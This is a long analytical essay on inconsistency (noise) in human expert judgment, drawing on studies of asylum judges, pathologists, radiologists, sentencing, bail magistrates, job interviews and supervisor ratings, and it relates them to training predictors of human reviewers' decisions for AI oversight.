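A judge's last decision can also affect the next one. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, studied 150,357 decisions by 357 American asylum judges. The courts assign cases to judges at random, and each judge generally hears them in the order they were filed, so after adjusting for local trends, one applicant's success should have no bearing on the next applicant's chances. But judges were 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum if they had just granted it to the previous applicant. In some groups of cases the effect reached 3.3 points, and the researchers estimate that it reversed about 2% of the decisions there. The effect was stronger among judges who granted asylum about half the time, and weaker among more experienced judges.

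The same tendency appeared in an experiment with loan officers in India, who reviewed loan files in random order and knew that their decisions would not affect any real loan. Among officers with moderate approval rates whose pay did not depend much on accuracy, up to 9% of decisions would have gone the other way without the influence of the previous decision. Better rewards for accuracy and more time spent on the file both reduced the effect.

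Baseball umpires' calls come closer to a repeat test, because cameras record where each pitch went. Umpires were 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike if they had called the previous pitch a strike, even when comparing pitches in the same place. Near the edge of the strike zone, the effect more than doubled. The cutoff model predicts a larger effect near the edge. If the previous call moves the cutoff by a tenth of a standard deviation, the chance of a strike changes by 4 percentage points for a pitch at the cutoff, but only half a point for a pitch two standard deviations away.

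One possible reason the previous case matters is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of similar outcomes is less likely than it really is. In an earlier draft of *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2014) model a judge who treats cases like balls drawn from an urn and not put back. If the judge imagines ten cases, five of them deserving, then the expected chance of another deserving case falls from 1/2 to 4/9 after one deserving case and to 3/8 after two, although the real chance is still 1/2. The judge combines this mistaken expectation with the evidence in the case, then compares the result with a threshold.

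Alternatively, an applicant may look weaker after a strong one, which is called the contrast effect. Chen and colleagues found that the strength of the previous case made no further difference once they accounted for the judge's decision in it, which favours the gambler's fallacy as the explanation. They could not rule out the contrast effect, because their measures of strength were imperfect.

### Known causes and the remainder

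A developer who knew the time since the last break, or the previous decision, could give this information to a predictor. The gain depends on how much of the variation it explains. For a yes/no answer to one case, the variance splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = variance of q + average of q(1 − q),

where q is the chance of "yes" in particular known circumstances and p is its average across them. The variance of q is the part that a predictor can learn from those circumstances, and the rest is what they leave unexplained.

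If a parole request has a 60% chance of success just after a break and a 30% chance at the end of a session, and is equally likely to come up at either time, its overall chance is 45%. Without information about timing, the best prediction is "no", which is right 55% of the time. Using the timing to predict "yes" early and "no" late raises accuracy to 65%. This is a useful gain, but the timing explains only 9% of the variance in decisions (0.0225 out of 0.2475).

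Knowing the previous decision usually improves predictions less. For an asylum case with an even chance of success, an effect of 3.3 points would raise the best possible accuracy from 50% to just under 52%. The strongest effect among the loan officers would raise it to about 59%. In the full set of asylum decisions, where judges granted 29% of applications, an effect of 0.5 points would almost never change the best guess.

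Some causes have real effects, but ones so small that they are barely worth recording. In *Mood and the Malleability of Moral Reasoning*, Chen and Loecher (2019) examined 1.5 million American judicial decisions and found that immigration judges denied an additional 1.4% of asylum petitions on the day after their city's football team lost. Bad weather had a similar effect. Researchers need huge samples to detect effects this small, and a predictor would need similar amounts of data to learn them.

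None of these studies had a judge decide the same case twice, so they can't show how much of the occasion noise the known causes explain. The rest may include causes nobody recorded, such as a remark that stuck in the reviewer's mind or a detail they skipped, so it may not be truly random.

Even if we knew exactly why a person's answers vary, predictive oversight would still have a problem. A predictor may learn how breaks and previous cases affect a reviewer's answers, but when the system consults nobody, there is no real reviewer whose last break or previous case it can take into account. So someone must decide which circumstances the predictor should assume, or whether it should average over them.

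## Medicine

Consistency is easier to test in medicine than in court. A biopsy slide or an X-ray stays the same, so a doctor can read it again months later, perhaps without recognising it.

### Scoring a lung cancer test

Some lung tumours carry a protein called PD-L1, which makes them more likely to respond to the drug pembrolizumab. Pathologists, the doctors who examine tissue samples, stain a piece of the tumour and estimate what percentage of its cells carry the protein. The choice of treatment depends partly on whether the estimate reaches 1% or 50%, so a small difference between two estimates can change what a patient is offered.

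*Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* (Bänfer, Diezko et al., 2026) reports results from courses that 751 pathologists attended in 2016 and 2017. In the two-day courses, participants scored 20 cases on the first day and 25 on the second. Fifteen of the second day's cases were repeats with new identifiers, which gave 4,441 pairs of readings by the same person. The researchers also compared all 16,214 readings from the one-day and two-day courses with a reference score that three specialists had agreed on after scoring each case separately.

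| | 1% cutoff | 50% cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Same reader, one day apart | 95.9% (kappa 0.87) | 91.4% (kappa 0.83) |
| Reader and expert reference | 95.6% (kappa 0.84) | 87.3% (kappa 0.74) |

When pathologists judged the same cases a day later, they put about one in 12 on the other side of the 50% cutoff. Of these changes, 171 were upward and 207 were downward, so the pathologists do not seem to have moved together towards a new standard.

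These figures may overstate consistency because the two scorings were only a day apart, and anyone who recognised a case could have repeated the first score. They may also understate it because the organisers chose many cases with scores near the cutoffs, where the cutoff model predicts the most changes. Ordinary patients would probably include more easy cases.

The second row of the table is also easy to misread. Bänfer and colleagues call it inter-reader agreement, but it compares each participant with the experts, and participants may have agreed less with each other. If every case were equally hard, two people who each matched the reference 87.3% of the time would match each other only 0.873² + 0.127² = 78% of the time. (They would agree more often than this if the errors were concentrated in a few cases.)

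One case did have many apparent errors. The experts scored it at 60%, but the participants' average was 44.6%, and 48.2% of them put it below the 50% cutoff. Two participants picked at random would have agreed about which side it belonged on only half the time. Noise alone doesn't explain the 15-point gap between the participants' average and the experts' score. Either hundreds of trained pathologists tended to underestimate this tumour or three experts overestimated it, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

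### Breast biopsies

PD-L1 cutoffs divide a percentage that pathologists can at least try to count. The boundaries between breast diagnoses are less clear because the tissue varies continuously. Pathologists sort biopsies into categories that run from benign, through atypia (abnormal cells that raise the risk of cancer) and ductal carcinoma in situ, or DCIS (abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts), to invasive cancer.

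In an American research programme, 115 pathologists from eight states each diagnosed 60 biopsies, using one slide per case. The researchers compared these diagnoses with the consensus of three experts. In a repeat study, 49 pathologists diagnosed the same 60 slides twice, at least nine months apart, so they were much less likely to remember their first answers.

| Diagnosis | Same pathologist, two occasions | Two different pathologists | Pathologist and expert panel |
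|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 92% | 89% | 96% |
| DCIS | 84% | 79% | 84% |
| Atypia | 53% | 43% | 48% |
| Benign without atypia | 84% | 77% | 87% |

The pathologists were quite consistent about invasive cancer, but for atypia they agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only slightly more than half the time. This inconsistency matters because a patient diagnosed with atypia may be offered closer monitoring or preventive drugs.

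Comparing the first two columns gives a rough estimate of how much of the disagreement is occasion noise. Pathologists would agree with colleagues as often as with themselves if they all had the same tendencies and varied only from one occasion to another, whereas they would always agree with themselves if each had fixed views. For atypia, pathologists disagreed with themselves 47% of the time and with a colleague 57%. Dividing 47 by 57 suggests that occasion noise makes up about 80% of the system noise, measured in squared units. For the other three categories, it makes up 70% to 76%.

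The calculation uses the earlier formula, which splits the variance of a yes/no answer into two parts. Let q be the probability that a particular pathologist gives a slide a certain diagnosis, and p the average of q across pathologists. The probability that two readings by the same pathologist disagree is, on average, twice the mean of q(1 − q). For readings by two different pathologists, it is 2p(1 − p). Dividing the first probability by the second gives the share of the variance that remains when the pathologist stays the same.

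Kahneman and his co-authors tentatively conclude that stable pattern noise is generally the largest component, but these results do not fit that conclusion. Some pathologists may have permanently changed their standards over the nine months, and the calculation counts such changes as occasion noise. However, these changes would have to account for a large part of the changed diagnoses to reverse the result. When a second pathologist disagrees with the first about atypia, the first might well have given a different diagnosis on rereading the slide, so the disagreement does not necessarily mean that their standards differ.

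Before they discussed the cases, all three experts gave the same diagnosis for only 75% of the 240 biopsies in the programme. Their individual diagnoses matched the consensus they later reached 90% of the time overall, but they too had more trouble with atypia, where the figure was 80%. The researchers had no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predicted patients' outcomes any better than the participants' diagnoses did. The panel's answers are a reasonable ground truth for scoring a predictor, but a different panel might have reached a different consensus on some cases.

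Pathologists can agree fairly well on a broad diagnosis but less well on a narrower category within it. *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?* (Ma, Semsarian et al., 2023) reviewed research on whether pathologists can distinguish low-grade DCIS from other diagnoses, and found at most moderate agreement. Women with DCIS are usually offered surgery, although the low-risk form may never cause harm.

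### Surgical advice

Doctors must also decide what to do about a diagnosis. Rutkow's 1982 survey asked surgeons from five specialties about a set of cases and later asked them again. According to a review of noise in medicine by Dlugos and colleagues, the surgeons reversed at least 20% of their answers on 12 of the 19 cases. They reversed more than 40% on one case and fewer than 10% on two.

The surgeons disagreed with each other on many of the 19 test cases. Agreement was above 90% on only five and below 70% on eight. They were not simply careless, since more than 95% of them gave the same answer on eight of nine control cases.

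Lasting differences between surgeons probably explain much of this disagreement. If every surgeon had the same 65% chance of recommending an operation each time, independently, about 65% would recommend it, and they would reverse 2 × 0.65 × 0.35 = 45.5% of their answers when asked again. By the same reasoning, all eight cases with less than 70% agreement should have had reversal rates above 40%, but only one case in the whole survey did. So most of these surgeons must have leaned one way or the other, even though they changed their minds fairly often.

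Recent research still finds doctors changing their decisions on repeated cases, although surgeons now have better scans and more guidelines than when the survey was done more than 40 years ago. *Preliminary accuracy, inter- and intra-rater reliability* tested a four-point tool that helps clinicians decide which patients to refer for a suspected tear in a neck artery. Five raters judged 40 cases twice. The most consistent rater changed one referral decision (98% agreement with their own first decisions), and the least consistent changed ten (75%). Five raters are too few to show much about clinicians in general, but the results show that an average can hide large differences in consistency.

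Teams of specialists can also disagree. In *Treatment variation in acute management of patients with aneurysmal subarachnoid hemorrhage*, specialist teams from five hospitals considered 15 descriptions of patients with bleeding from a burst artery in the brain. All five teams agreed about whether to treat the artery in 12 cases. In the other three cases, the number of teams that would have treated it was one, two and four. Christiano suggested that the human reviewer in his scheme could be a committee, but different committees may give different verdicts. No team considered a case twice, so the study does not show whether a team would give the same answer again.

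### X-rays and scans

Readers of medical images spend much of their time confirming that something is absent, which makes it easy to overestimate their consistency. In *Clinicians’ Agreement on Extrapulmonary Radiographic Findings in Chest X-Rays*, Pehrson, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the part of a labelling scheme for training AI that covered findings outside the lungs, such as fractures and enlarged hearts. Six clinicians labelled 100 chest X-rays, then labelled them again at least three weeks later.

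The average same-reader kappa was 0.94, which the researchers describe as almost perfect. But they used a version of kappa that fixes chance agreement at 50%, even for a finding that clinicians rarely mark. When a clinician marked a finding in one round, the chance that the same clinician marked it in the other was only 38% on average. The chance that a different clinician also marked it was 25%.

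Both results can be true of the same answers. Suppose a clinician reads 100 X-rays twice and marks a fracture on one of them in both rounds, on three in only one round, and on 96 in neither. Percent agreement is 97%, so the adjusted kappa is 2 × 0.97 − 1 = 0.94. But only two of the clinician's five marks, or 40%, have a match in the other round. These invented counts are very close to the averages in the study.

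Pehrson and colleagues conclude that clinicians can identify these findings reliably, whatever their experience, but their evidence is much stronger for absent findings than for present ones. They chose the X-rays mainly for lung findings, so some labels were too rare to give a useful estimate. But even for fractures, agreement between readers was 26%. Agreement was much higher, at 81%, for subcutaneous emphysema (air trapped under the skin). A developer training a predictor on these labels would want to know the agreement for each finding, since the overall kappa could hide serious problems with the findings that matter most.

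Routine breast cancer screening in England shows the same difficulty. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) analysed scans from 401,682 women. Two readers independently decided whether to recall each woman for more tests. At first screenings they agreed 93.6% of the time, but both chose to recall only 48% of the 10,721 women whom at least one reader wanted to recall. At later screenings overall agreement rose to 97.2%, but the share chosen by both was 46%.

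Cohen's kappa was 0.62 for both groups. Quinn and colleagues argue that kappa is unsuitable for screening because it depends so heavily on how common recalls are. At first screenings, percent agreement was lower for women who turned out to have cancer (89.8%) than for other women (93.6%), but kappa was higher (0.79 versus 0.59), which they regard as a distortion.

The counts suggest that kappa also reflected a real difference, because readers agreed about recalls much more often when the woman had cancer. When at least one reader wanted to recall a woman, both did in 84% of cases if she turned out to have cancer and in 45% if she did not. Percent agreement obscures this, as it did in the example where blocking was rare.

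Pairs of equally cautious readers still disagreed. Agreement was lowest when both readers had high recall rates, apparently because they recalled different women. This looks like pattern noise, since level noise would be small between readers with similar rates. No reader read the same scans twice, so the study can't show whether the pattern would last.

Readers can also be far more consistent with themselves than with each other. In *Image Quality of 1.5 T MRI Using Dual‐Type Deep Learning Reconstruction*, three readers rated qualities such as the sharpness of pancreas scans. When they rated the scans again, they gave the same score 85% to 91% of the time, depending on the quality. Two different readers gave the same score only 31% to 68% of the time, so each reader seems to have applied a personal standard consistently. By the calculation used for the biopsies, occasion noise accounts for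 less than half of the disagreement, and possibly much less.

### Noise by other names

Medical researchers have studied inconsistency for decades, but seldom under the name "noise". Dlugos and colleagues searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for "noise" or "random variability" together with "medical decision making". They got 2,082 results, of which 11 met their criteria, and added three studies from reference lists. The reviewers themselves classified the types of noise in these 14 studies, identifying level noise in eight, stable pattern noise in five and occasion noise in three.

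The total is small partly because of the search terms. The breast biopsy studies are not among the 14, although they appeared years before the search. Such research usually uses the terms "reproducibility" or "intraobserver agreement", so someone looking for evidence on noise should search for those too.

The reviewers classed three studies as showing occasion noise, but they describe repeated answers only in Rutkow's. In another of the three, trainee gynaecologists faced distractions, such as a pager, during an operating task and were asked about patients on the ward. Of these trainees, 63% made at least one unsafe decision. This is evidence that circumstances affect judgment, but it doesn't measure how often a doctor would change an answer under ordinary conditions.

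The reviewers use "pattern noise" loosely to mean same-rater reliability, which could also mislead someone reading repeat studies. The MRI readers' scores hardly changed, so they had little pattern noise by that definition. They could still have had stable pattern noise, because a test that compares each reader only with themselves cannot detect it.

### What affects the size of the inconsistency

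Agreement depends heavily on the diagnostic category, as atypia shows, and on how close a case is to a cutoff. Other features of a sample can also make a case hard. Bänfer and colleagues found seven PD-L1 cases with unusually low agreement. They suggest that some were close to the 1% cutoff, while others had patchy staining, inflammation, dead tissue or damage from preservation.

Doctors can partly tell which cases are likely to produce disagreement. In the breast biopsy research, pathologists matched the expert panel on 81% of the slides they rated easier and 62% of those they rated harder. They matched it 79% of the time when they felt confident and 60% of the time when they did not. Recording a reviewer's confidence with each label would therefore give some warning that the label might be unreliable, although confident pathologists still disagreed with the panel on about a fifth of slides.

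Bänfer and colleagues suggest that their training courses contributed to the high agreement, but they did not test participants before training or compare them with untrained pathologists. Merck, which sells pembrolizumab, sponsored the courses, and several of the researchers worked for the company that ran them. Participants in the one-day and two-day courses both matched the experts about 85% of the time at the 50% cutoff on the 20 cases that both groups scored.

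In an earlier study, ten pathologists scored 60 PD-L1 cases in two rounds, with an hour of training in between. The training made no significant difference. Same-reader agreement at the 50% cutoff was 91.3%, about the same as on the two-day courses. At the 1% cutoff it was 89.7%, compared with 95.9% on the courses. Either training or the choice of cases might explain that gap.

Regular practice may help too. Pathologists who read at least 20 breast cases a week matched the panel 80% of the time, compared with 72% for those who read fewer than five. Practice may improve judgment, or better pathologists may choose or receive more of this work. In the chest X-ray study, clinicians with one or two years' experience repeated their labels about as consistently as those with more than ten, but each group had only two people.

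Training also teaches a predictor the standard in use at the time, which may later change. *Low‐risk prostate lesions* (Semsarian, Ma and colleagues, 2023) describes a study that applied modern criteria to prostate samples first diagnosed between 1985 and 1995. The new diagnosis was more serious in 66% of cases and less serious in only 3%. Random variation would have produced a more even split, so most of these changes probably reflect the new criteria. A predictor trained on the original diagnoses could be badly out of date even if it matched them very well.

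The medical data also show that agreement depends on the mix of cases. The 20 PD-L1 cases used in both courses included no clear positives (scores of 70% or more). On these cases, kappa with the expert reference at the 50% cutoff was about 0.62, compared with 0.74 for the full set of readings.

The breast biopsy researchers deliberately included many cases of atypia and DCIS, and on that mix the pathologists matched the panel 75% of the time. According to The ASCO Post's *Some Diagnostic Variability in Interpreting Breast Biopsy Slides*, the panel would confirm about 92% of diagnoses in ordinary American practice, where far more biopsies are plainly benign. It would confirm more than 97% of diagnoses of invasive cancer and of benign tissue without atypia. But it would confirm only about 38% of atypia diagnoses and would consider more than half of them too serious, because benign biopsies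 are so common that the small share mistaken for atypia can outnumber the real cases.

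## Courts

Courts don't sentence the same defendant twice to test whether judges agree, so researchers compare judges in other ways. Some send many judges the same written case, which shows how much the judges disagree on it, but the sentences are hypothetical. Others compare the real decisions of judges who are randomly assigned cases, but each case then has only one decision.

### One file, fifty judges

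In 1974 the federal trial judges of Connecticut, New York and Vermont ran an experiment on their own sentencing. Over six weeks, 50 of them read roughly 30 presentence reports, which probation officers write about convicted defendants, and gave the sentence they would impose in each case. *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) concentrates on 20 real cases of kinds that these courts often saw. Four of these cases show the range of sentences.

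| Offence | Most severe sentence | Median | Least severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion | 20 years, $65,000 fine | 10 years, $50,000 fine | 3 years |
| Bank robbery | 18 years, $5,000 fine | 10 years | 5 years |
| Tax offence | 3 years, $5,000 fine | 1 year, $5,000 fine | 3 months, $5,000 fine |
| Transporting stolen securities | 3 years | 3 years' probation | 1 year's probation |

The differences in sentencing came from many judges, not just a few eccentric ones. In both the extortion and the robbery case, at least six judges gave 15 years or more and at least six gave 5 years or less. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether the defendant should go to prison at all. Parole would have narrowed the gaps in time served, but it couldn't help a defendant whom one judge would have jailed and another would have released.

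The judges may have taken less care than usual because no real person's future depended on their answers, and a few of the sentences they gave were unlawful. But they all read the same report on each defendant, whereas in practice different probation officers might describe similar defendants differently. Partridge and Eldridge concluded that the experiment was a reasonable guide to what happened in court. Experience didn't seem to make judges' sentences more alike.

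To test whether sentences differed because some judges were harsh and others lenient, Partridge and Eldridge ranked the judges by severity in each of 13 cases, from 1 for the harshest to 50 for the most lenient. Only three judges stayed near one end of the ranking. Another had an average rank of 27, close to the middle, but gave the second most severe sentence in one case and the least severe in another.

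Of the 50 judges, 29 had an average rank within three places of the middle. If the ranks had been drawn at random for each case, about 27 would have. The averages were more spread out overall than random ranks would make them, mainly because of a few very severe judges, but level noise still accounts for only about a tenth of the variance in the ranks. The rest is pattern noise. Partridge and Eldridge point out that every judge might have had a rational and consistent explanation for these sentences. But the ranks would look much the same if many judges had varied from week to week, and the study can't show which is true because no judge sentenced the same defendant twice.

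### Splitting up the disagreement

Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981), in *Sentence Decisionmaking*, asked federal judges across the country to sentence 16 imaginary offenders, each guilty of bank robbery or fraud. The judges learned seven facts about each case, such as the offender's age, criminal record and role in the crime. The main analysis covered 208 judges. The average prison term was seven years, and the variance in prison terms divided as follows.

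| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between the cases | 45% |
| Differences in judges' average severity | 21% |
| Interactions, mainly between judge and case | 34% |

By the definition used earlier, the reliability of these sentences was 0.45. The other 55% of the variance was system noise, about two fifths of it level noise and three fifths pattern noise. The published sums of squares imply that system noise was about 4.3 years, which is large for an average term of seven years.

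Some of the pattern noise was probably stable. Judges' differing reactions to robbery and fraud explained 11.7 percentage points of the variance, but would have explained only about 2 if judges had reacted to individual cases purely at random. A passing mood is unlikely to account for this, since each judge sentenced eight robbers and eight fraudsters. Judges seem to have had lasting disagreements about how much worse one crime is than the other.

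Clancy and colleagues understate the disagreement about whether to imprison someone when they call it "modest". They base this on judges' average severity, which explained only 10% of the variance in that decision. Interactions explained another 53%, and much of that presumably came from judges who disagreed about particular offenders.

The judges also had different aims. After sentencing, they named the main purpose of some of their sentences, such as deterring others or rehabilitating the offender. In only three of the 16 cases did a majority name the same purpose. Judges who wanted to keep an offender off the streets often gave the longest terms, and those who hoped for rehabilitation often gave the shortest. (They named the purpose after choosing the sentence, so some may have been rationalising.)

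### Real cases, assigned at random

Real decisions are harder to compare because a judge who grants few requests may have received weak ones. Random assignment solves this problem because every judge should then receive about the same mix of strong and weak cases. If approval rates still differ widely after each judge has decided many cases, the difference must come from the judges or from something that goes with them, such as how their courtroom works.

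*Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) applied this reasoning to 140,000 asylum decisions by 225 immigration judges in the United States. In the Miami court, Colombian applicants had a 5% chance of success with one judge and an 88% chance with another. The asylum officers who handle many claims before they reach a judge also differed greatly. In one regional office, some officers granted asylum to none of their Chinese applicants, while others granted it to as many as 68%. TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned* later suggested that the differences between judges had grown.

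Random assignment tells us less about individual cases. Suppose two judges each grant half of their requests. They might agree about every case, or they might disagree about every case, and their averages would be the same. Fischman (2014), in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, works out what the averages do reveal. If one judge would grant a share p of all the cases and another a share q, the share on which they disagree is

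at least |p − q|, and at most the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q.

Two judges disagree least when the stricter one grants only requests that the other would also grant, and most when the requests they grant overlap as little as possible.

| First judge grants | Second judge grants | Least disagreement | Most disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 29% | 62% | 33% | 91% |
| 5% | 88% | 83% | 93% |

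The second row uses the shares of liberal votes that Clarence Thomas and Ruth Bader Ginsburg cast on the Supreme Court from 2000 to 2009. Supreme Court justices hear cases together, so Fischman could check how often the two actually disagreed, which was 41% of the time. The third row covers the two Miami judges, whose averages are so far apart that they must have disagreed about most Colombian applicants if their cases were comparable.

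Most pairs of judges are less extreme, and their averages show little about how much they would disagree on the same case. The judges in the 1974 experiment mostly had similar average ranks, so a random-assignment study of similar sentences might have found little difference between them and would have missed most of their disagreement.

### Asking a magistrate twice

None of these studies measured whether a judge would decide the same case the same way twice. Partridge and Eldridge left such inconsistency out of their definition of disparity, and Clancy and colleagues noted that their figures probably understated total inconsistency because they measured only disagreement between judges. The studies of parole rulings and asylum decisions described earlier show that circumstances can affect a judge's decisions, but not how often a judge would change a decision on seeing the same case again.

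The psychologist Mandeep Dhami tested how consistently English magistrates, most of whom are part-time volunteers, make bail decisions. They decide whether a defendant waits for the next hearing at liberty, under conditions such as living at a particular address, or in custody. According to The Independent's *JPs inconsistent on bail decisions erratic*, Dhami gave more than 80 magistrates 27 imaginary cases, plus duplicates of seven of them with only the name changed. More than two thirds of the magistrates made different decisions on at least one of the seven pairs, and experience made no difference.

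This result is compatible with magistrates repeating roughly 85% of their decisions, about as often as the pathologists repeated a diagnosis of DCIS. A magistrate with a 15% chance of changing each repeated decision, independently from case to case, would decide all seven pairs consistently only 0.85⁷ = 32% of the time. The true rate of repetition could be higher or lower, depending on whether the changes were concentrated in a few cases or a few magistrates, and on how many magistrates recognised the duplicates.

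*Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way* (Dhami, 2001), the full account of this research, reports that the magistrates were all highly confident in their decisions. They had little chance to learn if they were wrong, since the English system had no formal procedure for telling them how their decisions turned out. Dhami also found that a simple rule, which looked through a few facts and based the decision on just one of them, predicted the magistrates' decisions better than two models that weighed all the evidence together. A person can therefore be fairly predictable without being entirely consistent or using much of the information in the file.

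### What the guidelines changed

Worries about unequal sentences led Congress to pass the Sentencing Reform Act in 1984. The act created a commission to write guidelines for federal judges, and these took effect in November 1987. Under the guidelines, the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's criminal history determine a range of prison terms. The top of the range is generally no more than 25% or six months above the bottom, whichever is greater. At first judges had to stay within the range unless they had one of a limited set of reasons to depart.

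Differences between judges shrank but didn't disappear. In 1986 and 1987, the average sentences given by two typical judges with comparable caseloads differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months. From 1988 to 1993, they differed by about 11%, or 3.9 months. The gap shrank less in months than in percentage terms because sentences had become longer.

In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Booker* that the binding guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, because they let judges increase sentences based on facts that no jury had found. The court made the guidelines advisory instead. The legal scholar Crystal Yang then linked almost 400,000 defendants to their judges and found that differences between judges had doubled since the change. Since differences fell when the guidelines became binding and rose when they became advisory, the guidelines probably had an effect.

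These figures all compare judges' averages, so they mostly measure level noise. The guidelines may well have reduced pattern noise too, since a narrow range limits what any judge can do in a particular case. But averages can't show whether the guidelines did this, or whether they moved some of the variation to prosecutors, whose choice of charges affects which range applies.

### Uniform sentences and different defendants

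Many people object that guidelines make sentences more consistent by ignoring things that matter. Two people who carried the same quantity of drugs may face the same sentencing range even if one is the only parent of three small children. The federal guidelines long listed family ties as not ordinarily relevant. If such differences matter, giving both people the same sentence treats them unequally, and no measure of disagreement between judges would reveal it.

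Clancy and colleagues reply that judges' freedom to fit the sentence to the defendant also lets sentences vary with the judge. Differences in the judges' values, their views of the justice system and the region they worked in explained about 40% of the variance in their average prison terms. On this view, judges already follow "self-made guidelines" that differ from judge to judge. The same-file experiments support this reply, because when 50 judges read about the same defendant, their disagreement can't reflect differences between defendants.

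The figures for the 16 imaginary offenders allow a rough check of whether tailoring sentences to individuals justified this much noise. If the judges' average sentence for each offender was correct, their actual sentences had a mean squared error of 18.6 squared years. Giving every offender seven years would have reduced that error to 14.9.

Giving every offender the same sentence would have produced a lower mean squared error than the judges did. Hardly anyone would call that just, since a first-time accomplice in a small fraud would serve as long as an armed robber with four convictions who had injured someone. Mean squared error doesn't capture everything we want from a sentence. A rule that considered only the type of crime and the offender's record would avoid the worst of this unfairness, and its error would be about 4. Real defendants differ in many more ways than these imaginary ones,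 so the rule's error would be larger in practice, but it would have to be much larger to match the judges' error here.

Strict uniformity may not be the right answer to inconsistency, even when the inconsistency is serious. For asylum decisions, Ramji-Nogales and colleagues preferred better training and stronger, more independent appeals to enforced quotas. The immigration law scholar Stephen Legomsky, responding to their findings in Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*, also warned against drastic measures.

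### When nothing can prove a sentence right

The comparison above had to assume that the judges' average was correct, because nothing that happens later can show what the sentence should have been. Even if a robber never offends again after ten years in prison, eight years might have been fairer. Bail decisions are a little easier to check. If magistrates release someone who then fails to return to court, they have some evidence of a mistake, though they learn nothing about what the people they locked up would have done.

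Legal philosophers disagree about whether there is always a correct answer to a legal question. Ronald Dworkin held that the law always determines one, even if judges sometimes miss it. Others think that the law sometimes leaves the choice open. Some sceptics say that the law is only what courts will in fact decide, in which case a judge can't be wrong.

Fischman shows that data can limit what each side may consistently believe, though they can't settle the dispute. In one of his examples, seven judges receive similar cases at random and grant 10%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 35%, 50% and 60% of them. If every case has one right answer and the judges have equal caseloads, they must get at least 13% of cases wrong on average, and the error can be that low only if 30% of the requests deserve to succeed. If no judge is ever wrong, the law must leave at least half of the cases open, because the most generous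 judge grants 50 percentage points more than the strictest. Intermediate positions are also possible. If the law leaves 15% of cases open, for example, the judges must get at least 7% wrong.

These figures are minimums, and the true error could be far higher because judges can share the same mistakes. If a judge who decides every case correctly joins a court whose members share mistakes, disagreement rises even though the court makes fewer mistakes.

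Scoring a predictor of sentences therefore requires choosing a standard first. The average of many judges' sentences is one option, but it keeps any bias the judges share and may change when new judges join the court. A guideline range or an appeal court's view could serve instead, though each also rests on somebody's judgment of what the sentence should be.

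## Hiring, job performance and peer review

Employers and scientific conferences also depend on judgments that are hard to prove right. Interviewers, supervisors and reviewers weigh many qualities of a person or a paper and combine them into one score or decision.

### Two interviewers, one candidate

*Employment Interview Reliability*, a 2013 analysis by Huffcutt and colleagues, combined 125 estimates of how closely interviewers' ratings match, with a total sample size of 32,428. The average correlation was 0.74 when the interviewers sat on the same panel and 0.44 when they interviewed the candidate separately.

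Panel members hear the same answers, so they disagree mainly because they judge those answers differently. Separate interviewers may also ask different questions, and the candidate may be tired or inattentive in one of the interviews. If the two groups of studies were otherwise alike, about 44% of the variance in ratings would come from lasting differences between candidates, 30% from what happened in the particular interview, and 26% from who was judging. This split is rough, partly because panel members can influence each other. But an employer who tested consistency by comparing panel members' scores would miss more than half of the noise.

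The panel figure is the closer comparison for predictive oversight, because two people who review an AI system's action usually see the same record of it.

Interviews are more reliable when they are structured, meaning that every candidate gets the same questions and interviewers score the answers by set rules. In an earlier meta-analysis, Conway, Jako and Goodman (1995) estimated that unreliability alone would keep the correlation between interview scores and job performance below 0.67 for highly structured interviews and below 0.34 for unstructured ones. Standard questions made more difference when interviewers met the candidate separately, presumably because panel members hear the same questions anyway.

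### The dispute over supervisors' ratings

To find out whether an interview or a test picks good employees, researchers usually compare its scores with supervisors' later ratings of the people hired. If those ratings are noisy, a good test will look worse than it is. People who design tests have therefore argued for decades about how noisy the ratings are.

In *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings*, by Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt (1996), two supervisors' ratings of the same employees' overall performance had an average correlation of 0.52. The correlation was higher, about 0.81, when one supervisor rated the same people twice.

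These two figures give a rough split of the noise, excluding level noise, which correlations don't measure. About 0.19 of the variance changes when the same supervisor rates again, and 0.48 changes when a different supervisor does. Occasion noise is therefore about 40% of the measured noise (0.19 out of 0.48), and stable pattern noise is about 60%. For the pathologists who reread breast biopsies, occasion noise was 70% to 80%. Memory of the first rating can distort this comparison, as in any repeat test, and so can real changes in an employee's work.

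Murphy and DeShon's *Interrater correlations do not estimate the reliability of job performance ratings* (2000) rejected using figures like 0.52 as reliabilities. Doing so treats two supervisors like two versions of the same exam, which measure the same thing and differ only by random error. But supervisors often see different parts of a person's work. Suppose an engineer writes careful code and is rude in meetings. A supervisor who reads the code gives a high rating, and one who runs the meetings gives a low one. Both ratings may be accurate, and each supervisor would probably give the same rating again. The correlation between supervisors can also make ratings look more reliable than they are, for example if both have heard the same false rumour.

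Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones called this position radical and defended the exam model. They argued that reliability is separate from validity, which is whether ratings measure what they are supposed to. Murphy and DeShon replied in *Progress in psychometrics* that the exam model is less realistic than one that allows for several sources of variation.

We can use the correlation of 0.52 to estimate how much of a rating would stay the same under a different supervisor, but not how much of the rest is error. Chew and colleagues made a similar point about annotators who consistently read a sentence differently from one another.

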